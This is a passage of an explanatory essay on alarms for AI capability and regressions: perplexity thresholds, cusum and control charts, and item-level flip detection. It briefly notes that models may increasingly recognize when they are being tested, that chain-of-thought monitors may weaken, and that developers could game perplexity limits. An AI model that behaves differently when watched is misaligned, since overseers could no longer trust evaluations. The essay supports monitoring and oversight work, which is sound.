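Pachocki thinks of AI development as two steps. Pretraining creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning (further training with rewards) bring those abilities out. Perplexity measures the first step directly, and he expects it to stay useful after today's benchmarks saturate. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

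The best argument for an averaged alarm is that developers can use it without waiting for a model to succeed at something dangerous. They can measure the loss repeatedly during training and stop the run early. Researchers can also estimate the loss before training starts, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, along with the model's size and the amount of data. A single-event metric gives less notice because its value can't change until the model first succeeds or fails.

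Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The milestone for crossing them should be concrete, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects current methods of checking whether a model behaves as intended to become less reliable as perplexity falls, and models to recognize more often when someone is testing them.

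Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if developers succeed in making it share human aims, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and think the conditions for passing the first should concern how well people can monitor the models. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations.

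Altman and Brockman have described an alarm with a metric and an action but no threshold, since neither post gives a number for the first limit. Diario TI, in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, adds that they do not say who would check that developers obeyed the limits or what would happen to one that didn't. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from private code. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, nevertheless welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

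### Where to put the limit

The right perplexity threshold for an alarm is hard to determine. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Du and his colleagues learned that 2.2 was an important value by training models past it. Developers can therefore use perplexity as an early sign that something is likely to change, but not to predict what will change or whether it will be dangerous. A developer could still set a limit slightly below the current best model's perplexity and require a thorough investigation when a new model reaches it. That would be cautious, but most of the alarms might be false.

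The other large gap is that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, grew from minutes to hours. An alarm based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress and sounded in 2026, when the loss began to fall steeply again. Perplexity can therefore only be one of several metrics, as OpenAI accepts.

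Developers are also hard to compare because each company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so a limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to dangerous capability levels than they are. If GPT-4 had used a tokenizer that cut the same code into 30% more tokens, and had predicted the code as a whole equally well, its log-perplexity would have been 0.91/1.3, or 0.70, which is in the range where Pachocki expects abilities beyond those of any model so far.

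There is a simple correction for this. Bits-per-byte divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits-per-byte = L × (number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits-per-byte in a response that Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's models, because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But bits-per-byte doesn't correct for training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, regardless of its other abilities. For now, the metric is most trustworthy for comparing models in one company's series, though Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer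 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their perplexity look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that a company could raise its perplexity with little loss of the abilities it cares about. Manheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily spoil the result on a particular text on purpose. An outside tester with a secret text would make this harder, but would not address Stein-Perlman's other complaint, that a limit on pretraining leaves companies free to improve their models afterwards.

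### Unequal steps

Even a perfectly measured score may distort differences in ability. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Test scores are more reliable for ranking people or models than for measuring the distances between them. In the exact-match table, per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95% in steps of 5 points, while exact match rises by 3, 8 and 24 points. There is no particular reason to treat either column as the true scale of ability. The comparison with IQ doesn't help, because psychologists set the spacing of IQ points by convention.

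A given drop in perplexity probably represents a larger gain in capability as models improve. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some text is unpredictable, and Pachocki says nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. He expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would eliminate half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

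An alarm can tolerate some distortion of the scale. It only has to sound when the score crosses a threshold, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so a limit of 0.70 on log-perplexity is the same as a limit of 2.01 on perplexity. Distortion becomes a problem when a developer wants a safety margin, as Google does, because setting one requires knowing how much ability lies between the alert threshold and the critical level. A margin of 0.05 that was generous around GPT-4 could be far too small near the floor. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down can also depend on whether the graph shows a score or its logarithm.

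### Failures that vanish in the average

Averaging is the main weakness of these metrics as reliability alarms. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied how models copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type copies some endlessly growing string correctly and with near-total confidence, it must copy other strings incorrectly with a log-perplexity close to zero. Their experiments used a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, the two perplexities converged, while the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed.

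Perplexity can get worse while accuracy gets better, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under a simplified formula for questions with two options, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse log-perplexity of 0.93, and would need to be right 87% of the time to match the first model's score. A dangerous-capability alarm that triggered only when perplexity fell would miss this improvement. The example is extreme, and it applies less to models whose confidence matches their accuracy.

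The copying result is harder to dismiss, because it depends more on averaging than on anything specific to perplexity. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 bits and gives each of the first 999 correct bits a probability of 99.9%, but gives the last correct bit only 1%. It will almost certainly get the copy wrong, yet the last bit adds less than 0.005 to the log-perplexity, about a tenth of the gap between 0.80 and 0.76.

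## The case for combining quick triggers with accumulated evidence

The third view is that developers don't have to choose between alarms set on single failures and alarms set on the average. The first kind would catch the copying error that disappears in the average, but a slow decline with no striking failure might set off only the second. Developers should decide how many false alarms and how much delay they can tolerate, then use whichever rule or combination of rules does best within those limits. Factories have monitored their products this way for decades, so statisticians know a good deal about how the rules compare.

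### Two control charts

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A worker measures a product at regular intervals, plots each measurement, and looks for a fault if a measurement is more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and nothing is wrong, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 measurements. The chart is a single-event alarm because one extreme measurement is enough to trigger it.

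In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the measurements up. His cumulative sum, or cusum, is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above the usual mean, and k is a fixed allowance. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. While the process is steady, x averages zero and subtracting k tends to lower the sum. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of low values can't offset a later rise. If the mean rises by more than k, the sum tends to climb. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects a fall in the mean.

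A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an example with a usual mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops like this:

| Measurement | Value | x | Cusum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.491 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 59.762 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 59.462 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
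| 10 | 59.302 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 55.679 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 57.155 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

The cusum signals at measurement 12, the fifth since the change. A Shewhart chart would not have signaled at any of the 15 measurements in the example, because all of them fall within its limits of 35 and 65. The cusum also gives a rough estimate of the new mean, here 55.2. This estimate is too low because the formula counts from the last time the sum was zero and so includes six measurements from before the change.

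According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, each point on a Shewhart chart uses one sample, while each point on a cusum chart uses every sample so far. This is not quite true of Page's formula, because earlier samples no longer affect the sum once it returns to zero.

### Accumulation can be fast

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the number of measurements a chart takes on average to sound. It should be long if nothing has changed and short after a real change. The textbook chapter gives these figures:

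| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | Cusum | Cusum with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.02 |

The cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it also goes longer between false alarms. After such a shift, each new measurement has only a 2.3% chance of landing outside the Shewhart limits, and the chart doesn't take into account how many earlier measurements were also somewhat high. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, because the cusum often needs a second measurement to reach its limit. Even a shift of five standard deviations adds only 4.5 to the cusum on average, just short of the limit.

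The head start in the last column begins the sum at half the limit instead of at zero, for times when trouble is more likely. Engineers use it after restarting a repaired machine, in case the repair didn't work, and a developer could do the same after updating a model.

So an alarm that accumulates evidence need not be slow, as long as it doesn't wait to fill a batch. If a factory plots the average of every five measurements on a Shewhart chart, it needs about 22 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation. That is half as many as when it plots them singly, but twice as many as the cusum needs. For a shift of three standard deviations, batches are slower than single measurements, because the chart can't signal before the fifth measurement. The comparison is a little unfair to batches, which produce a false alarm only once in 370 batches, or 1,850 measurements. AI evaluators usually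 work in batches too, running a whole benchmark before they look at the score.

### Adapting the cusum to passes and failures

The run lengths in the table assume normally distributed measurements, but most AI evaluations produce successes and failures. Page's formula still works if x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the dangerous task whose success rate rises from 1% to 2%, k can be set to 0.0144, which lies between the two rates, and h to 5. A model whose rate stays at 1% then causes a false alarm roughly once in 12,000 attempts. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm sounds after about 700 attempts. If it jumps to 30%, the alarm takes only about 20 attempts, because six successes close together are enough to trigger it.

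An alarm that sounds at any success is still the better choice if the old model could not do the task at all, because it would detect a 2% success rate much sooner than the cusum would. So a developer could use the any-success alarm for tasks that no earlier model has solved, and a cusum for tasks that models already solve occasionally.

The developer also has to choose k and h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift you want to detect, which gives the shortest delay for that shift among cusum charts with the same false-alarm interval. A small k suits small shifts but makes the chart slow to react to large ones. The limit h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a cusum to decide when a model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning. It states that,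 for sums built from log-likelihood ratios, setting h to log γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. In the dangerous-task example, raising h from 5 to 6 roughly doubles the interval between false alarms, to 26,000 attempts, but when the rate is 2%, the delay grows only from about 700 attempts to 900.

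### Running both at once

A developer rarely knows in advance how large a change will be. Factories often handle this problem by running a Shewhart chart to catch large shifts alongside a cusum to catch small ones. Using both produces more false alarms. The textbook chapter warns of the same problem with the Western Electric rules, which make a Shewhart chart signal at suspicious patterns as well as at extreme points. These rules detect small shifts sooner but greatly shorten the interval between false alarms.

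Two charts with false-alarm intervals of 370 and 465 measurements will together produce a false alarm about every 200 measurements. Widening the Shewhart limits from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations raises the combined interval to about 380. A shift of five standard deviations would still cross the wider limits at the first measurement 93% of the time, so the combination keeps most of the speed that justified adding the Shewhart chart.

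A single chart can do nearly as well. The exponentially weighted moving average gives the latest measurement a weight λ and lets the older ones fade:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1).

With λ = 0.4 and suitable limits, this chart has the same false-alarm interval as the Shewhart chart. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in 12.7 measurements, compared with 43.9 for the Shewhart chart, and a shift of three standard deviations in 1.95, compared with 2.00. At λ = 1 it is a Shewhart chart, and as λ shrinks it behaves more like a long-run average. So for detecting a change in the mean, the choice between single events and averages is largely a choice of how quickly to discount old results.

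These alarms can't catch a harm that doesn't show in the metric they track. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on "negative flips", tasks on which a newer model does worse despite improving overall. A cusum of the overall score would either not trigger or register an improvement. To catch negative flips, a company needs a separate alarm for the individual cases it cares about. This is the best reason to keep both kinds of metric rather than one well-tuned average.

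*Test Before You Deploy* also points out that companies that use a hosted model may not know when to test, because providers sometimes update a model without changing the address customers use to reach it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes continuous monitoring instead. The company scores every interaction for a property such as safety or reliability and uses an alarm like Page's to detect a lasting change in the scores. The change may come from the model, the tools it uses, the rules for when it refuses, or the kinds of questions people ask. An alarm doesn't show which of these is the cause, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the model got worse.

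### Two-stage alarms

Running alarm rules in sequence reduces false alarms, whereas running them side by side increases them. In a two-stage alarm, a single event triggers a repeat test, and the developer takes major action, such as withdrawing the model, only if the repeat test also finds a problem. If the stages are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection power of 95%, the combined alarm has a false-alarm rate of 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% and a power of 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%.

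A stage with those properties might consist of 150 attempts at a task that the old model solves 0.07% of the time and the new one 2% of the time, with any success raising an alarm. When nothing has changed, the two stages take an average of 165 attempts in total, because the second 150 are needed only one time in ten.

The decision to sound the alarm should use both results rather than the second alone. Suppose the developer still runs the second 150 attempts only after a success in the first 150, but sounds the alarm only if there are at least three successes in all 300. The number of attempts is the same as before and the power is still about 91%, but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

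The first stage limits the power of the whole alarm, because no repeat test follows if it misses the change. Starting with 30 attempts instead of 150 would limit the power to 45%, regardless of the second stage. The first stage should therefore be easy to trigger, as Sato wants an alarm to be, and the second can be strict.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on the two stages making errors independently. If a faulty grading program caused the first alarm and also grades the repeat, it will probably make the same mistake again. A second stage with new tasks or a human grader is more informative. A failed repeat does not always refute the first success, because a short test can easily miss a rare ability. The developer should therefore also check whether the original success was genuine.

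### Intermediate warning levels

Developers can also prepare a series of increasingly severe responses. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that its model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2). The company still introduced protective measures for both. A 2026 proposal criticizes such measures as discretionary, because no trigger fixed in advance requires them. The proposal would keep the two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them.

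The argument is that a developer can hardly ever prove that its model has crossed a high threshold, because nobody can ethically test whether the model can take someone all the way to a working novel weapon. But the developer can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold by naming just one step that is missing or uncertain, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The intermediate levels would be based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial (an experiment that tests how much a model helps people), or how often a human has to correct the model. Reaching a level would indicate that a particular bottleneck was getting easier to pass, and would trigger protections the developer had committed to beforehand. A developer that didn't want to escalate would have to explain why.

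This differs from a two-stage alarm because a lower level gives earlier notice of a problem instead of confirming one. The idea is sensible, but it is not yet an alarm because the proposal gives no numbers for the levels, and its author admits to lacking the expertise to set them. Without numbers, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate, and each extra level adds another chance of a false alarm. False alarms matter less if the lowest levels trigger only mild, reversible measures, such as extra testing.

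### Does waiting for confirmation cost time?

The best experimental evidence comes from a related kind of alarm that monitors a model while it writes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and score every token, and set each probe's threshold so that 5% of healthy responses would trigger a false alarm. In one experiment, they compared an alarm that sounds at the first flagged token with alarms that require 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, adjusting the threshold each time to keep the false alarm rate the same.

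For Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, the median first alarm came this many tokens after the repetition began:

| Probe | 1 flag | 16 in a row | 64 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the original model, layer 5 | 108 | 110 | 114 |
| With extra trained parameters, layer 5 | 76 | 78 | 103 |
| With extra trained parameters, layer 11 | 44 | 48 | 80 |

Requiring consecutive flags filters out isolated ones in healthy responses, so the threshold for each flag can be lower. The probes therefore flagged many more tokens. The first probe in the table flagged 96% of the repetitive text, up from 57%. But the alarms did not come earlier, because many of the extra flags appeared before there were enough in a row to trigger one.

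Requiring confirmation did not make the warning earlier, but it caused less delay than one might expect. An alarm that needs 64 flags in a row can't sound until 63 tokens after the first of them, yet the median alarm came only 6 to 36 tokens later than with a single flag, because its lower threshold made up for much of the wait.

The permitted false-alarm rate had a bigger effect on timing. With a probe that reads the original version of Apertus-8B-Instruct, another open model, the median first alarm came 38 tokens after the repetition began when 1% of healthy responses were allowed to trigger an alarm. It came 172 tokens before the repetition began at 5%, and 253 tokens before at 10%. A claim about early warning therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues mention an earlier detector, based on a cumulative sum, that gave more than 1,300 tokens of warning but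 had a false-positive rate between 24% and 34%.

Requiring consecutive flags is also a fairly crude way to accumulate evidence. One unflagged token resets the count to zero, but it would lower a cusum only slightly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested whether cusums could detect a different failure, when a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a cusum with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the change, while a simpler detector that judged each token separately took 31. These delays cover only the cases each detector caught, and some of the advantage may come from the learned score rather than the accumulation. Both detectors took much longer than the theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens.

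### Few releases and no steady state

A response contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, but a developer releases only a few models a year. If the developer tested one new model every two months and plotted one score for each, a cusum would take about 20 months to detect a shift of one standard deviation. By then the developer might have released several unsafe models. The cusum would detect a large jump between two models much sooner, but a single-event alarm would catch that too.

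One solution is to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Weekly tests would produce ten data points in ten weeks. But Page's method assumes independent measurements of a process that stays the same until something goes wrong. A model in training is supposed to improve, and each checkpoint closely resembles the one before, so a cusum of its abilities would eventually set off an alarm in every successful run. The developer could instead plot the gap between each result and a forecast, so that the alarm sounds when abilities grow faster than expected. But if the forecast were slightly too low throughout, the errors would add up until they caused a false alarm.

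For a single release, it is better to accumulate evidence over repeated attempts by one model than over successive models. Any change has already happened before testing begins, so the test doesn't need to detect when it occurs. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which is closely related to the cusum, keeps a running total of the evidence and stops once it clearly favors one answer. To tell a success rate of 2% from one of 1%, with 1% false alarms and 90% power, a fixed-length test needs about 1,900 attempts. Wald's test needs about 1,000 on average if the rate has doubled and 700 if it hasn't. Automated tasks can produce that many attempts in hours, but an uplift trial with human participants can't feasibly produce them.

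Confirmation can still take too long when people are already using the model. If a repeat test takes a week, a real danger could continue for that week. The developer could restrict the affected feature at the first alarm and restore it if the repeat test finds nothing. Some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, can't be undone, so the developer may have to respond fully to the first alarm without waiting for confirmation.

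## Whether harmful changes hit a few cases or many

A repeat test can only confirm a change that the metric registers, and whether the metric registers it depends on how the damage is distributed. A concentrated change affects a few cases strongly, as when a model that multiplies well starts getting only 7 × 8 wrong. A spread change affects many cases slightly, as when the model becomes a little less reliable on every multiplication problem. An alarm that detects one kind well can be almost useless for the other.

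### Two ways to damage a multiplication table

Suppose each version of a model has a 0.1% chance of failing any given product up to 99 × 99, independently of the rest. A harmless update leaves that rate alone but changes which products fail. This resembles the randomly scattered gaps that Sato suspects in the smaller Qwen models. The chance that a version gets all n² products of size n or smaller right is

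P(ZEH ≥ n) = 0.999^(n²).

All the versions have the same error rate, but their ZEHs differ. The median is 26, and the middle half lie between about 16 and 37. Two of Sato's Qwen models fall within that range, the 7B at 22 and the 32B at 33, although the 7B makes nearly five times as many errors as the 32B.

If the error rate doubles to 0.2%, the median ZEH drops to 18, which would still be unremarkable for an undamaged version. Accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, but that drop represents about ten errors on top of the usual ten, or three standard errors.

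Now leave the rate at 0.1% and break only 7 × 8, so that the model always gets it wrong. ZEH can't be higher than 7, while accuracy falls by 0.01 points, a third of a standard error. A developer could set one alarm to sound at a ZEH of 7 or lower and another to sound at 16 or more errors in the 9,801 products. They would sound this often:

| | ZEH of 7 or lower | 16 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
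| Nothing has changed (false alarms) | 6% | 4% |
| The error rate doubles everywhere | 12% | 82% |
| Only 7 × 8 breaks | 100% | 7% |

Each alarm detects the change it is unsuited to at a rate barely above its false-alarm rate. The table slightly overstates how well the error count would work in practice, because it assumes that the developer knows the normal error rate from a long record. If the developer had only one older version for comparison, ten extra errors would amount to about 1.8 standard errors.

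The ZEH alarm catches the broken product because 7 × 8 is small. If 70 × 80 broke instead, ZEH would change only if the model got every product up to 79 × 79 right, which fewer than 0.2% of versions do. A developer who cares about particular products of any size can list them and sound the alarm if any of them fails. If each product has a 0.1% chance of a random error, a list of 50 would cause a false alarm for about 5% of versions.

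### The largest deviation and the sum

Statisticians have a general version of this result. Suppose an evaluator scores each test item by how much worse the new version does on it, measured in standard errors. The scores vary by chance around zero for unaffected items and around some higher value for affected ones. To find out whether any items are affected, the evaluator could look at either the largest score or some kind of total.

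*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the sum of the squared scores, which classical analysis of variance uses, with the largest single score. If only one of p items has changed, the sum of squares can detect it only if the change is at least on the order of p^(1/4) standard errors, whereas the largest score can detect a change of about √(2 log p) standard errors. For 9,801 items, that is roughly 10 standard errors against 4.3. The largest score can't reliably detect much smaller changes, because among thousands of unaffected items a few will be about four standard errors off by chance.

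A plain average is even worse at finding one bad item. The sum of 9,801 scores has a standard deviation of 99, so one item would have to change by 99 standard errors to move the sum by one standard deviation. But the average is better than the largest score at detecting a small change spread across all the items. If every item got worse by 0.03 standard errors, the sum would rise by about three standard deviations, while the largest score would hardly move.

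According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, a total, the sum of squares, is essentially optimal when at least about √p of the p items have changed (99 of our 9,801). The largest score is essentially optimal when no more than about p^(1/4) have changed (10 of 9,801). Between these limits, both are suboptimal and sometimes powerless.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, had already found a method that works in the middle. One of their examples is spotting a bioweapon attack early, when a few places report slightly more symptoms than usual but no single place looks alarming. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist proud of having 11 significant results at the 5% level. The psychologist had run 250 tests, so chance alone should have produced 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison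 at many significance levels α and takes the largest excess:

HC = max over α of √n × (share of items significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Donoho and Jin proved that, with enough items, higher criticism detects whatever the best possible test could detect, even if the evaluator doesn't know how many items changed or by how much. But the number of items needed can be very large. In one borderline case they calculated, even with ten billion items, the expected signal was below the level that chance produces. For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, the boundaries at √p and p^(1/4) are therefore rough guides at best.

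ZEH depends on where the first failure occurs rather than on how unusual the failure is, so it is not quite the "largest score" in this theory. Measuring how unusual a failure is usually takes repeated attempts. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) shows that, with yes-or-no data, the limits of detecting rare effects also depend on whether the number of repeats is well below or well above the logarithm of the number of items. For example, if a model normally gets a question right half the time, one wrong answer is no evidence of a harmful change. With 9,801 such questions, an alarm would need about 18 wrong answers in a row on the same question to keep false alarms below 5%.

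Fewer repeats are enough when failures are normally rare. Suppose the 0.1% chance of error applies independently to each attempt, and a tester asks for each product ten times. An alarm that sounds if any product fails at least three times would go off falsely in about 0.1% of rounds. If 70 × 80 started to fail half the time, the alarm would sound in 95% of rounds, regardless of the size of the numbers. The tester could also use the same 98,010 answers for an alarm on the total number of errors, and so watch for changes that affect a few products as well as changes that affect many.

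### Answers that flip in both directions

The theory leaves open whether harmful changes in language models usually affect a few cases or many. Much of the evidence points to a third pattern, in which a model gets worse on some questions and better on about as many others.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes, which make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, on models mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven sets of questions, the quantized models' accuracy differed from the originals' by 2% or less. But under five of the six schemes, many answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% in the worst case. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, two of the schemes flipped between 12% and 30% of answers.

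It is surprising that right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips balance, because a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the model's first and second choices tend to be closer when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original model gets 650 out of 1,000 questions right. It would lose about 33 right answers and change about 46 wrong ones. If a third of those 46 landed on the correct option, it would gain about 15 right answers. Accuracy would fall by less than 2 points, although 48 answers would have flipped between right and wrong.

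Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization appears to add roughly symmetric noise to each token's log-probability, making some tokens more likely and others less likely. Noise of this kind has little effect on the average log-probability, from which perplexity is calculated.

Dutta and colleagues say that a stable accuracy score might be enough, even when answers flip, if the model's real work closely matches the benchmark. But when they tested open-ended conversation, with GPT-4 as the judge, the compressed models with many flips were significantly worse. These models had become worse at other work while their accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed stable. This decline is a better reason to worry about flips than the flips themselves, because half of the flips are improvements.

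Further training can have a similar effect. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tasks with 512 questions each. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Mean accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off.

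### Comparing two versions item by item

A developer can see these changes by giving both versions the same questions and sorting the results into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, newly wrong and newly right. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the last two groups, while the flip rate depends on their sum. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, tasks averaged about 18 newly wrong answers and 18 newly right ones, so accuracy hardly changed even though about 37 answers flipped (the counts are rounded).

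The comparison also shows the developer which answers to read. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) includes a question about Judy, who teaches five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, misread "5 dance classes, every day, on the weekdays" as one class a day and, with correct arithmetic, answered $2,925. A developer who reads 18 newly wrong answers can find out whether they share a problem like this misreading, which a percentage can't show.

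Researchers disagree about which metric should trigger an alarm. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so its makers should measure how much the two differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* argues that the flip rate alone is the wrong measure of damage. Its McNemar test is designed not to raise an alarm when 18 answers change from right to wrong and 18 change from wrong to right.

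Whether flips should raise an alarm depends on whether people rely on particular answers or on overall accuracy. If a pharmacy has checked a model's answers to 500 common questions by hand and built its procedures around them, 18 newly wrong answers are a problem, and 18 improvements elsewhere don't make up for them. For someone with an unpredictable stream of new questions, the two models are equally good on this evidence, so an alarm triggered by flips would be false.

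A flip alarm also needs a baseline, because some answers flip even when the model hasn't changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by switching the software that runs the model, restarting it or grouping requests differently. A developer can measure the baseline by testing the old version against itself. If 3% of 512 answers flipped in that test, or about 15, then 37 flips after an update would be more than five standard deviations above the baseline.

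### A tenth of the questions, a quarter of the accuracy

Repeated attempts can show how much a model's accuracy on each question has changed, instead of only whether its answer flipped. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models this way on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They left the models unchanged and added about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words, which a robust model should ignore, before each question. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts.

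If Δ_i is the change in the share of right answers to question i, the ordinary average is the mean of Δ_i. Zhang and colleagues add two metrics. Instability is the mean of |Δ_i|, so gains and losses can't cancel. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Both would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect, because results vary by chance between sets of 20 attempts. To correct for this, the researchers simulated comparisons using only the answers given without extra text, then subtracted the instability and degradation they found in those simulations.

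| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of an average hiding a loss. Its overall accuracy did not change, but it lost almost 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. The model with the highest instability in the study, 13.6%, mostly improved, and its average rose by 8.5 points, so the instability figure is less striking than it looks. Some harm does show up in the average. An ordinary accuracy alarm could have caught DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 5.9-point loss on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

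The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the change. By the statisticians' standard, this still counts as a spread change, because a tenth of 500 questions is 50, well above the boundary of √500, or about 22, at which the sum of squares becomes the better test. The 37 flips among 512 questions in the Qwen3-4B experiment are also above the boundary. In both cases, the plain average fails because gains offset losses, not because too few questions changed. The remedy is to add up the changes without letting them cancel, as instability and the flip rate do. An alarm on the first or largest failure would discard most of the evidence.

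However, these studies would probably miss a change that affects very few requests. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a random set of 500 questions has only a 5% chance of including an affected one. The evidence therefore shows that two-sided changes are common, but it can't rule out that changes causing severe harm in rare cases are common too.

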